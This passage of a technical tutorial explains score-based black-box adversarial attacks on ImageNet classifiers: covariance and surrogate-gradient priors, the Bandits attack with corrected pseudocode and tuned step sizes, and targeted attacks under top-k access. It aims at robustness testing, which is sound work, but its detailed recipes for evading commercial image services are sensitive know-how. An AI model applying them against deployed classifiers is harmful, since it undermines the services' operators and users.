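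On large photographs, nearly all of the benefit came from having fewer unknowns rather than from learning which unknowns to use. One reason may be that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct photographs, not gradients. If its training images look different from the target's inputs, the decoder may be unable to produce the perturbation the attack needs, in which case extra queries won't help.

### A fitted covariance between pixels

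Tiling treats two entries of the gradient as identical if they fall in the same square and as unrelated otherwise. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sahu, Shukla and Kolter, 2020) instead models how strongly each entry depends on its neighbours. It assumes that the gradient is normally distributed with mean zero and inverse covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Only three or four numbers determine $\Lambda$, such as one for all its diagonal entries and one for all pairs of adjacent pixels.

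In the model fitted to MNIST, the expected value of a gradient entry is about 0.24 times the sum of the entries above, below, left and right of it, with a small correction for the diagonal neighbours. If all the neighbours equal 1, the model predicts about 0.92.

To fit these numbers for an ImageNet classifier, Sahu and colleagues query ten other images in ten random directions each. The attack on a new image then has two parts:

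1. Measure how the loss changes along smooth wave patterns, starting with the lowest frequencies. The model predicts that the gradient is largest along these.
2. Combine the measurements with the model to get the most probable gradient, and take one step of size $\epsilon$ along its signs.

For the second part, let the rows of $X$ be the perturbations, $\ell$ the measured changes in loss and $\sigma^2$ the assumed noise in each measurement. The estimate is

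$$\hat g = \big(\Lambda + X^T X/\sigma^2\big)^{-1} X^T \ell/\sigma^2$$

If $\Lambda$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, this would be least squares with a penalty on the length of the estimate. The off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ let a measurement at one pixel also change the estimate for its neighbours. Because $\Lambda$ uses the same few values at every position, a Fourier transform makes the calculation feasible even with 150,528 rows.

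The table shows success rates and average queries per success for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a limit of 1,000 queries. Parsimonious is a combinatorial search, and "NES, wave patterns" is NES with wave patterns instead of random noise.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5%, 453 | 55.7%, 464 | 45.0%, 448 |
| NES, wave patterns | 84.4%, 395 | 70.5%, 406 | 53.6%, 418 |
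| Bandits, both priors | 85.8%, 141 | 77.5%, 190 | 68.4%, 204 |
| Covariance model | 95.2%, 57 | 92.0%, 84 | 75.0%, 170 |
| Parsimonious | 99.1%, 165 | 97.3%, 179 | 79.9%, 254 |

Smoother directions alone raised NES's success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points. The rest of the gap between NES and the covariance model could have more than one cause, because Sahu and colleagues also replaced many small steps with a single large one. Their attack did better than Parsimonious below about 450 queries and slightly worse above that.

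On MNIST, Sahu and colleagues' attack fooled the classifier more often than the white-box fast gradient sign method once it had about 75 queries. They attribute this to information their model carries over from other images, but that information cannot make an estimate more accurate than the exact gradient, which the fast gradient sign method already uses. It seems more likely that the exact gradient is not the best guide for one large step. The queries measure the loss some distance from the image, so they may better reflect how the loss changes over the whole step.

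The model describes an average image, so it applies the same covariance to a plain sky and to a face, and it doesn't indicate where in the picture the classifier is most sensitive. The fitted numbers are also specific to one classifier, so a tester should refit them after the classifier is updated.

### The gradient of another model

A surrogate can supply information about the particular image. The attacker computes its exact gradient on their own computer and uses it as a guess for the target's. In P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free estimation), Cheng and colleagues tilt the random directions towards this guess. With $v$ for the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, each direction is

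$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else.

The best weight depends on $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. If $\alpha$ is negative, the attacker reverses $v$. With $k$ directions per estimate, Cheng and colleagues derive

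$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2k-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dk-\alpha^4d(d+2k-2)-1}$$

for $\alpha^2$ between $1/(d+2k-2)$ and $(2k-1)/(d+2k-2)$. Below this range the best weight is 0, and above it the best weight is 1. In the latter case, P-RGF returns the surrogate's gradient and skips the $k$ measurements.

For 50 directions on Inception v3, the range of $\alpha$ is 0.0019 to 0.019. P-RGF therefore relies entirely on the surrogate even when the surrogate's gradient is nearly 89 degrees away from the true one, because 50 random directions give a worse estimate. The table gives the cosine between the P-RGF estimate and the true gradient, calculated from the method's error formula.

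| Weight $\lambda$ | Useless surrogate, $\alpha = 0$ | Weak surrogate, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Better surrogate, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| best weight | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.050 |

A small fixed weight of 0.05 is a safe choice because it loses almost nothing with a useless surrogate and gets most of the benefit of a better one. With a weight of 1, a useless surrogate leaves the attack with no information at all.

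The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ and has to estimate it from queries. By definition, $\alpha = \langle v, g\rangle / \|g\|_2$. One finite difference along $v$ gives the numerator. For the denominator, Cheng and colleagues measure the slopes along $S$ random unit directions $r_1, \dots, r_S$. Each captures $1/d$ of the squared length on average, so

$$\|g\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\langle r_j, g\rangle^2}$$

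They estimate the gradient's length from ten directions, and only every ten steps because it changes slowly. The estimate is typically off by about 20%, which is accurate enough to distinguish a useful surrogate from a useless one.

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF in untargeted $\ell_2$ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their perturbation limit was large, about 16.4 for an Inception v3 input, so their query counts are not comparable with those from tests with a limit of 4.0.

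| Method | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Surrogate, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| Surrogate, best weight | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Tiles and surrogate, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 98.2%, 1,047 | 99.7%, 634 | 99.5%, 552 |
| Tiles and surrogate, best weight | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

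With the best weight, the surrogate cut the average number of queries by 43% on Inception v3 and by 61% on ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate. Adding tiles reduced the average further, so the two priors contain partly different information. But with tiles, a fixed weight of 0.5 was worse on all three networks than using no surrogate.

The surrogate's gradient also matched the target's less well as each attack went on, and the calculated weight fell accordingly. An attacker who measures $\alpha$ only once, at the original image, would rely on the surrogate for too long.

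### When the surrogate is the wrong one

These results come from favourable conditions, because the surrogate and the targets were all ImageNet classifiers. The surrogate would probably match the target less well if the target were a service with private training data and its own list of classes. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues (2021) classify P-RGF as a score-based attack, a category they describe as needing no knowledge of the dataset. That description doesn't fit P-RGF, because the attacker needs a surrogate for the same task.

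The way the target was trained may matter more than its architecture. On 1,000 ImageNet images, *RobustBlack* (2024) found that targets trained to resist adversarial examples had gradients more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogates had very different architectures and sizes. *RobustBlack* also warns that adapting a transfer attack to one defence makes it weaker against ordinary models, so a robust surrogate isn't a safe default for an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained.

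Cheng and colleagues found a similar limit with a defence that removes noise from images before classifying them. The surrogate raised the success rate only from 50.3% to 51.4%, but tiles alone raised it to 83.7%. An assumption about images in general can therefore help more than a guess from one particular network.

A stronger transfer method can give a better guess of the gradient. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) replaces the surrogate's plain gradient in P-RGF with the direction from a more elaborate transfer attack. It also notes that such attacks work much better for some pairs of models than for others.

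Using several surrogates can reduce the dependence on any one of them, but their gradients may overlap, so adding them counts the shared part more than once. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) makes the surrogate directions perpendicular to each other, then measures each one separately and more precisely than the random directions, because the surrogates may differ widely in quality. The method is for services that return only labels, but separate measurement also makes sense when the service returns scores. In the weak-surrogate example above, using one of the 50 measurements on $v$ and adding the result to a random estimate would give a cosine of about 0.017, compared with 0.015 for P-RGF's best mixture.

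Other recent attacks use the surrogate only to choose which parts of the image to search. *GreedyPixel* (2025) ranks the pixels with a surrogate and tries them in that order, which takes fewer queries on average than a random order. Panebianco et al. restrict gradient estimation to the regions highlighted by a surrogate's saliency map, which shows the regions that influenced its decision. A bad ranking wastes queries but still lets the attack reach every pixel eventually, while restricting the attack to the wrong regions can exclude the pixels it needs.

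Generative models are another source of priors. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) cites AdvFlow, which starts from a pre-trained image generator and adjusts it with NES queries. The paper also notes that many attacks with priors still depend on a surrogate that transfers well or on extra training for the attack. Testers who report a low query count for such an attack should therefore include the surrogate, its training data and any queries spent on preparation.

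## Using the priors at every step: the Bandits attack

Plain NES throws away its gradient estimate after each step and draws new random directions for the next one. The Bandits attack keeps a single estimate for the whole attack and corrects it after every two queries. It uses the time-dependent prior by carrying the estimate from step to step, and the data-dependent prior by storing one number per tile instead of one per pixel value.

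### The attack as a bandit problem

Bandit optimisation is the study of repeated decisions with very little feedback. In each round, a player picks an action and learns only the loss of that action. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. The loss function may change between rounds, and the player wants to keep the average loss low, usually compared with the best single action in hindsight. Because one round reveals so little, the player keeps a running record, updates it after each round and uses it to choose the next action.

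In the Bandits attack, Ilyas and colleagues make the current guess at the gradient both the record and the action. If $v$ is this guess and $g$ is the true gradient of the classification loss, the bandit loss is

$$\ell(v) = -\langle g, v\rangle$$

This loss is low when $v$ points along the gradient. It changes a little in every round because the image moves, which changes $g$. The attacker never sees $g$, but a finite difference along $v$ measures the inner product. The attacker tries to lower this bandit loss in order to raise the classification loss.

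With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, $v$ has about 7,500 entries for Inception v3. The algorithm takes its form from the bandit framework, but the framework gives no guarantee for the attack. Ilyas and colleagues support the method with experiments and do not prove a bound on how many queries it needs.

### One round

Let $U$ be the operation that copies each tile's value to all of its pixels. The attack has four step sizes: the probe size $h$, the exploration size $\beta$, the learning rate $\gamma$ and the image step $\eta$. One round of an untargeted attack goes as follows:

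1. Draw a random vector $u$ with one normal number per tile value, scaled so that the length of $u$ is about 1.
2. Perturb the record both ways, to $q_+ = v + \beta u$ and $q_- = v - \beta u$.
3. Enlarge both to full size, query the classifier at $x + hU(q_+)$ and $x + hU(q_-)$, and compute the losses $L_+$ and $L_-$.
4. Compute the correction $\Delta = \dfrac{L_+ - L_-}{\beta h}\,u$.
5. Update $v$ with $\Delta$.
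6. Move the image one PGD step along $U(v)$, and return it to the allowed set if necessary.

On its own, $\Delta$ is a very poor gradient estimate because it comes from one random direction. The attack instead moves the image along $v$, which has accumulated the corrections from every round so far.

The printed pseudocode moves the image before updating $v$, so each step uses the $v$ from the previous round. But $v$ starts at zero, so the first step would divide zero by zero. Updating $v$ first avoids this.

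The pseudocode also checks the label of the current image in every round. Against a real service, this check is a third query, so omitting it would understate the query count by a third. An attacker can avoid most of these extra queries by reading the labels of the two probe images, which are close to the current image, and checking the current image only when one of those labels changes.

A comment in the pseudocode suggests drawing the noise separately for each pixel and averaging the correction over tiles afterwards. Drawing one number per tile, as in step 1, works better. With per-pixel noise, most of the measured change in loss comes from differences between pixels in the same tile, which the averaging then discards. This multiplies the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient by another factor of $c$, the cosine between the tiled gradient and the original, by a calculation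 like the earlier one for tiles. If $c$ is about 0.24, the similarity is about a quarter of what per-tile noise gives.

### Why two queries are enough

Measuring the bandit loss at one guess $q$ seems to take two queries, one at the shifted image and one at $x$:

$$\ell(q) = -\langle g, U(q)\rangle \approx \frac{L(x) - L(x + hU(q))}{h}$$

The correction uses only the difference between the bandit losses at $q_-$ and $q_+$. Both contain the same term $L(x)/h$, which cancels:

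$$\ell(q_-) - \ell(q_+) \approx \frac{L(x + hU(q_+)) - L(x + hU(q_-))}{h}$$

The attacker therefore never needs the loss at $x$.

If the loss is close to linear around the image, $v$ cancels as well. The two probe images differ by $2\beta h\,U(u)$, so

$$\Delta \approx 2\,\langle g, U(u)\rangle\,u$$

Each round is then an NES measurement with a single antithetic pair, made around $x + hU(v)$ instead of $x$. The attack's advantage comes from how it stores these measurements rather than from their quality. Suppose the gradient barely changes over 50 rounds. After those 100 queries, $v$ contains the same information as one NES estimate from 50 directions in tile space, but the attack has already moved the image 50 times, and it keeps $v$ for later rounds.

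The first few steps are almost random, but under $\ell_\infty$ they have little lasting effect. With the published image step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, a pixel value can cross the whole allowed range in ten steps. Once $v$ has a better sign for a tile, the attack can therefore undo its early mistakes there in about 20 queries.

### Getting the sign right

The signs in the paper's formulas conflict. Ilyas and colleagues define $\Delta$ as the estimated gradient of the bandit loss, which in the notation used here is

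$$\frac{L_- - L_+}{\beta h}\,u$$

This vector points towards higher bandit loss, and so lower classification loss, and the pseudocode then adds it to $v$. An attack that followed the printed formulas exactly would make the classifier more confident in the true class.

Step 4 above corrects the sign by swapping the two losses and keeping the addition. Subtracting the printed $\Delta$ instead would work equally well, but making both changes would restore the error. The error is easy to spot in a test run because the classification loss falls steadily instead of rising.

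### The two update rules

Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attack simply adds the correction:

$$v \leftarrow v + \gamma\,\Delta$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, every entry of $v$ has to stay between −1 and 1, and the attack uses an exponentiated update. It first converts each entry to a number between 0 and 1, $p = (v+1)/2$, which works like a degree of confidence that the tile should become brighter. Then it applies

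$$p \leftarrow \frac{p\,e^{\gamma\Delta}}{p\,e^{\gamma\Delta} + (1-p)\,e^{-\gamma\Delta}}$$

and converts back with $v = 2p - 1$. All of this happens entry by entry. Some algebra shows that it is the additive rule on a stretched scale:

$$\operatorname{artanh} v \leftarrow \operatorname{artanh} v + \gamma\,\Delta$$

An entry that many rounds have pushed in one direction changes slowly. For example, if $\gamma\Delta = 0.1$, an entry at 0 moves to about 0.10, but one at 0.95 moves only to about 0.96.

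The $\ell_\infty$ image step uses only the signs of $v$, which don't change when the scale is stretched. If both rules started from zero and received the same corrections, the additive rule would therefore produce the same image steps as the exponentiated one. The exponentiated rule keeps $v$ bounded, which limits how far the probes can be from the image.

Under both rules, a measurement from 1,000 rounds ago still counts in full, although the gradient may have changed since. If the gradient changes direction abruptly, the new corrections have to outweigh everything accumulated before. The earlier calculation for the time-dependent prior assumed instead that the attacker gives the old estimate the best possible weight in each round.

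### A round with numbers

In the earlier four-pixel example, the gradient is (2, 1, −1, −1), so the slope is 3 along the first tile (the first two pixels) and −2 along the second (the last two). The record is currently $v = (0.4, 0.4)$, so the attack would brighten both tiles, which is wrong for the second.

Let $\beta = 0.1$, $h = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, let the random vector be $u = (0.6, -0.8)$, and suppose the loss is linear with a value of 1 at the current image.

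| | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed record | (0.46, 0.32) | (0.34, 0.48) |
| Change to the four pixels | (0.0046, 0.0046, 0.0032, 0.0032) | (0.0034, 0.0034, 0.0048, 0.0048) |
| Loss | 1.0074 | 1.0006 |

The losses differ by 0.0068. Dividing by $\beta h = 0.001$ gives 6.8, so the correction is

$$\Delta = 6.8 \times (0.6, -0.8) = (4.08, -5.44)$$

The additive update gives $v = (0.808, -0.144)$. Its second entry now has the right sign, and the cosine similarity between the enlarged record and the true gradient has risen from 0.19 to 0.88. The maximum for any record with these tiles is 0.964.

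The exponentiated update gives (0.681, −0.120), which has the same signs. An $\ell_\infty$ step along the old record would have raised the loss by $\eta$, because it would have moved all four pixels up when two of them should have moved down. A step along the new record raises it by $5\eta$.

With the printed signs, the additive update would instead give (−0.008, 0.944), and the cosine would fall to −0.54.

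One round rarely helps this much on a real photograph. With 7,500 unknowns, a single random direction has a cosine of about 0.01 with the tiled gradient, so $v$ needs hundreds of rounds to become useful.

### The step sizes and what goes wrong

Ilyas and colleagues chose these settings by grid search:

| Setting | Symbol here | Symbol in the paper | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
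| Probe | $h$ | $\epsilon$ or $\eta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | $\gamma$ | $\eta$ | 100 | 0.1 |
| Image step | $\eta$ | $h$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Tile side | $s$ | – | 6 pixels | 6 pixels |

The paper's list of settings uses $\eta$ for both the learning rate and the probe, so someone copying them could easily swap the two. Under $\ell_\infty$, that would replace 0.1 with 100.

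The probe size determines how far the query images lie from the current image. The paper's definition of the bandit loss divides the guess by its length, but the pseudocode omits this division. The published probe size of 0.1 looks reasonable only with the division, because 0.1 is then the total length of the move and each pixel value changes very little. Without it, an $\ell_\infty$ record with entries near 1 and −1 would move every pixel value by 0.1, twice the limit for the whole attack.

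The division also stops the attack from lowering the bandit loss by making $v$ longer. The corrections therefore mainly turn $v$ towards the gradient, and they become weaker as $v$ grows.

If the probe is too large, the attack measures slopes where the loss behaves differently than it does near the current image. The two losses then differ noticeably, but the classification loss hardly rises, and $v$ stays poorly aligned with the true gradient. A tester with a local copy of a similar network can compute that alignment directly.

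The exploration size sets how much the two probe images differ. If it is too small, rounding error hides the difference in loss, and the record either stops changing or drifts at random. If it is too large, the difference in loss no longer approximates the slope near the image, and the symptoms resemble those of an oversized probe.

Under $\ell_2$, the product $\beta h$ is 0.0001. According to the pseudocode, the two probe images typically differ by about 0.0006 grey levels per pixel value. If a service takes ordinary image files, both probes would usually round to the same picture, so the tester would need a much larger exploration size.

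The learning rate can be as large as 100 because it multiplies very small numbers. The entries of $u$ are typically about 0.012, and those of $\Delta$ are about 1/3,750 of the length of the gradient in tile space.

The learning rate $\gamma$ in the pseudocode also has limited influence. The record $v$ starts at zero and is a sum of corrections that are all multiplied by $\gamma$, so as long as the loss is nearly linear, doubling $\gamma$ doubles the length of $v$ without changing its direction. The image step doesn't depend on that length, so a learning rate that is too low does little harm.

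A rate that is too high makes $v$ too long. The probes then lie far from the image or, if the code divides by length, become almost identical to each other. With the exponentiated update, an entry can also get stuck. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 1 or −1 once its artanh passes about 9 in absolute value, and the update can never move it again. A tester can detect this by counting such entries during a run.

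If the image step is too small, the classification loss is still climbing when the query budget runs out. If it is too large, the gradient changes so much between rounds that the old corrections in $v$ no longer apply.

The published values may not suit another setup. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly first ran NES, Bandits and a third attack with their published settings and found that the attacks performed below their best. They suspected that differences in software, models or input transformations were the cause. They then tuned all three on an artificial concave loss function, separately for each dataset and norm. On that function, Bandits did best towards the end of the query budget. Tuning this way uses no queries to the target, but a smooth artificial loss can't reproduce a classifier's rounding or abrupt changes of slope.

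### What each prior contributed on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues tested three attacks on Inception v3: NES, Bandits with only the time prior, and Bandits with both priors. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 randomly selected ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries per image, and tuned all three attacks by grid search. The perturbation limits were 0.05 under $\ell_\infty$ and 5.0 under $\ell_2$.

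The first query column gives the average over each attack's own successes, and the last gives the average over the images that NES fooled.

| Norm | Attack | Failures | Average queries | Average where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Time prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
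| $\ell_2$ | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| $\ell_2$ | Time prior only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| $\ell_2$ | Both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Under $\ell_\infty$, the time prior alone roughly halved the failures, and adding tiles removed 60% of the rest. Under $\ell_2$, the time prior alone cut failures by only about an eighth, and adding tiles halved the rest.

The query counts follow a similar pattern. On images that NES also fooled, the time prior reduced the average number of queries by 30% under $\ell_\infty$ and 18% under $\ell_2$. Adding tiles reduced the resulting averages by a further 42% and 59%, respectively.

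Under $\ell_\infty$, the time prior let the attack succeed on many images where NES failed. These harder images raise its average query count, which is slightly higher than that of NES (1,781 against 1,735). The last column avoids most of this problem by comparing the attacks on the same images.

The rows do not fully isolate the effect of the priors, because replacing NES with the time-prior version adds memory and also makes the attack move the image far more often. In the $\ell_\infty$ test, NES used 100 queries per step and could take 100 steps within the budget, while Bandits uses two queries per step and can take 5,000. In the $\ell_2$ test, NES used only 10 queries per step and could take 1,000 steps.

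This difference may partly explain why the time prior helped more under $\ell_\infty$. NES's settings came from a grid search, so NES presumably would not have done better just by taking steps more often. Even so, NES with momentum would have been a closer comparison, because it also carries old estimates forward.

Ilyas and colleagues also report no result for tiles without memory. Tiles might have brought a larger or smaller gain if they had been added to NES first. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose random-direction attack needed about 30% fewer queries with tiles on the same network. They used a different perturbation limit, so their figure can't replace the missing result.

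Ilyas and colleagues also tracked the classification loss and the cosine similarity between $v$ and the true gradient during the attacks. Both versions of Bandits raised the loss faster than NES and had better-aligned estimates in both norms. This supports their explanation that the lower query counts come from better gradient estimates and not only from a lucky choice of step sizes.

The paper's text overstates some of the results in its table. It says that Bandits with both priors fails six times less often than NES under $\ell_\infty$ and three times less often under $\ell_2$, but the failure rates in the table differ by factors of 4.8 and 2.2. It also says that Bandits needs five times fewer queries under $\ell_2$ on images that NES fooled, but the averages, 2,938 for NES and 999 for Bandits, differ by a factor of 2.9.

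### ResNet-50 and VGG16

Ilyas and colleagues then ran NES and the version of Bandits that uses both priors on two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with the settings they had found for Inception v3. This is closer to a real attack, because an attacker can't run a grid search on the target without using queries.

| Norm | Classifier | NES: failures, average queries | Bandits: failures, average queries |
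|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Inception v3 | 22.2%, 1,735 | 4.6%, 1,117 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-50 | 10.4%, 1,397 | 3.4%, 722 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | VGG16 | 10.5%, 764 | 8.4%, 370 |
| $\ell_2$ | Inception v3 | 34.4%, 2,938 | 15.5%, 1,858 |
| $\ell_2$ | ResNet-50 | 10.1%, 2,193 | 9.7%, 993 |
| $\ell_2$ | VGG16 | 11.6%, 1,244 | 17.2%, 594 |

Bandits needed about half as many queries per success as NES on both of the new classifiers, but its advantage in failure rate mostly disappeared. Under $\ell_2$, the two attacks failed almost equally often on ResNet-50, and Bandits failed about 1.5 times as often as NES on VGG16.

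The paper claims that its methods "strictly dominate NES" on every metric in both norms and use fewer queries for any desired success rate. This fits the Inception v3 results that the claim accompanies, but not the VGG16 results under $\ell_2$, where NES fooled the classifier on 88.4% of the images within the query budget and Bandits on 82.8%. Within that budget, NES reached an 85% success rate and Bandits did not. With 10,000 images, the gap of 5.6 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen.

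The paper's summary that Bandits fails two to five times less often also holds for only three of the six comparisons: the two on Inception v3, for which the authors tuned the attack, and the one on ResNet-50 under $\ell_\infty$.

The low average on VGG16 under $\ell_2$ is also misleading. Bandits averaged 594 queries over its own successes but 1,219 on the images where NES succeeded, almost the same as the 1,244 for NES. The average would normally be lower on images where a weaker attack succeeds, so the 1,219 figure probably counts Bandits' failed runs at the full 10,000 queries.

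The successful attacks used only 6% of the budget on average, so most of the failed ones were probably not close to succeeding, and a larger budget might not help much. The record may have settled on a poor direction, or the tiles may have ruled out the perturbations that would have worked on those images. The results suggest that the step sizes may also have been unsuitable, because with unchanged settings NES failed much less often on VGG16 than on Inception v3, while Bandits failed slightly more often. Bandits has more settings to tune, so its settings may transfer less well between classifiers.

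*Square Attack* (2019), which introduces a competing attack based on random search, later reran the Bandits code with its suggested settings and found fewer failures. The rerun used 1,000 ImageNet images and the same limits and query budget. Its failure rates count only images that the classifier originally got right.

| Norm | Classifier | Failures, 2018 paper | Failures, rerun | Average queries, rerun | Median queries, rerun |
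|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Inception v3 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | VGG16 | 8.4% | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| $\ell_2$ | Inception v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 |
| $\ell_2$ | ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 939 | 392 |
| $\ell_2$ | VGG16 | 17.2% | 10.2% | 511 | 196 |

The rerun used a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values. This may not explain the difference, because the code released with the paper, *blackbox bandits* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), uses the same version for its VGG16 option. The code's default settings may also differ from those in the paper.

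In the rerun, Bandits had a failure rate of 10.2% on VGG16 under $\ell_2$, slightly below the 11.6% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES. But *Square Attack* did not rerun NES, which might also have failed less often under the same conditions. The rerun therefore weakens the evidence that Bandits is worse than NES on VGG16, but it doesn't show that Bandits is better.

The medians are far below the averages, especially on VGG16 under $\ell_\infty$, where half of the successful attacks needed no more than 36 queries. That is 18 rounds, too few for $v$ to contain much information about 150,528 pixel values, even when they are grouped into tiles. Many of these images were probably so close to a class boundary that a crude blocky pattern was enough to push them across it.

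Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared Bandits with their own newer attack, SignHunter, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. SignHunter needed fewer queries in almost every setting. The exception was Inception v3 on ImageNet under $\ell_2$, where Bandits was more efficient at success rates above about 35%. SignHunter changes every pixel value by the same amount, while the entries of $v$ can differ in size, so Bandits can use more of a limited $\ell_2$ length on the tiles that matter most.

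For testing a new classifier under $\ell_\infty$, Bandits with both priors seems to be a better default than NES, since it failed less often on all three networks. Under $\ell_2$, a tester who can't retune Bandits should also run NES before counting an image as robust.

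## When only the top-k probabilities are returned

ZOO, NES and Bandits all compute their loss from the scores of particular classes, so they need those scores with every query. Under top-k access, the service returns scores for only the k highest-ranked classes. This hardly affects an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack starts without a score for its target class, which is usually outside the top k.

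In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the score of the true class. That class stays in first place until the attack succeeds, so the model returns its score at every step, even when k = 1. Suya and colleagues conclude that most attacks designed for full scores work unchanged in this case. DAEGEN, the untargeted attack in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020), uses only the top class's score. The margin loss also requires a second class's score, so k must be at least 2, and with k = 1 the attacker can use only the true class's probability.

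A commercial service may give several labels to the same object. In the 2017 version of the NES paper, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a photograph of a rifle that Google Cloud Vision had labelled "weapon" and "firearm", among other things. Lowering the score of one label would have left the others in place, so they minimised the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun", with a perturbation limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$. They did not want to count a switch between near-synonyms as a success, just as they would not count a tabby cat relabelled "Persian cat".

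The target class in ZOO's attack on the bagel photograph was "grand piano", which had a probability of 0.0006%. A service that returned only the top ten classes would almost certainly have left it out. Small changes to the image would not bring it onto the list, so the attacker could not compute a finite difference for it. Treating the missing score as zero would make every difference zero. Lowering the probabilities of the visible classes doesn't help either. If only the bagel logit falls, the softmax raises the probabilities of all the other classes in the same proportion, so "grand piano" stays below the hundreds of classes ranked between it and the list.

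An attacker who will accept any wrong class can target one that is already in the top k. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) does this in an attack that starts from a random input instead of a photograph. The random input may get a label such as "background", so the attack first lowers that label's score until it drops out of the top k. It then picks a target from the classes in the top k and raises that class's score. The same method would work on a photograph, but it is a weak form of targeted attack because the classifier already ranks the chosen class highly.

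### Starting from an image of the target class

To target an arbitrary class, Ilyas and colleagues start with an image that the classifier already assigns to that class, instead of the original photograph, so the target's score is available from the first query. They then gradually make the image look like the original while keeping the target class in the top k.

The attack gradually turns a picture of the target class into one close to the original photograph by shrinking the perturbation limit. It starts with a loose limit, $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$ in the published settings, and clips every pixel value of the target-class picture to within that distance of the original. Suppose a pixel value is 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the target-class picture. Clipping to the starting limit gives 0.7. When the limit has shrunk to 0.3, the value can be at most 0.5. At the final limit of 0.05, it can be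 at most 0.25, and the target-class picture has almost disappeared.

Shrinking the limit tends to lower the target's score, since it removes what made the image look like the target class. Between reductions, the attack therefore takes gradient steps that raise the score again, using NES estimates. With $x$ for the original image, $y^*$ for the target class and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for clipping to within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the two alternating operations are

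$$\epsilon_t = \min \epsilon' \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{rank}\big(y^* \mid \Pi_{\epsilon'}(x_{t-1})\big) \leq k$$

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x'}\; p_{y^*}\big(\Pi_{\epsilon_{t-1}}(x')\big)$$

The paper gives the condition on the target's rank as "less than k". This must be an error, because for k = 1 the target would have to rank above first place.

An attacker can't solve either problem exactly with a limited number of queries. Instead, the attack lowers the perturbation limit slightly, takes a step along the estimated gradient and checks that the target class is still in the top k.

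### The algorithm with its corrections

When a step pushes the target class off the top-k list, the printed pseudocode is supposed to try a smaller step, but no line reduces the step size, so it submits the same image forever. The paper refers readers to its source code for how the learning rate is adjusted. The pseudocode also has the same sign error as that for the full-score attack.

The pseudocode has two further errors that are easier to miss. First, it clips a candidate only after an earlier one has failed. If the target class stays on the top-k list, the attack keeps an image that may lie outside the current limit, while the recorded limit continues to shrink. Second, the stopping test checks the label of the original photograph instead of the altered image, so it would never pass.

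The version below corrects all of these. The shrink size is $\delta$, the final limit is $\epsilon_{\text{end}}$, and the step size $\eta$ starts at $\eta_{\max}$ for each new estimate.

1. Take an image of the target class, clip it to within $\epsilon_0$ of the original and query it. If the target class is not on the list, use another image or a larger $\epsilon_0$. Otherwise set $\epsilon = \epsilon_0$.
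2. Estimate the gradient $\hat g$ of $\log p_{y^*}$ at the current image $x_t$ from antithetic pairs.
3. Set $\eta = \eta_{\max}$ and propose a tighter limit, $\epsilon' = \max(\epsilon - \delta,\, \epsilon_{\text{end}})$.
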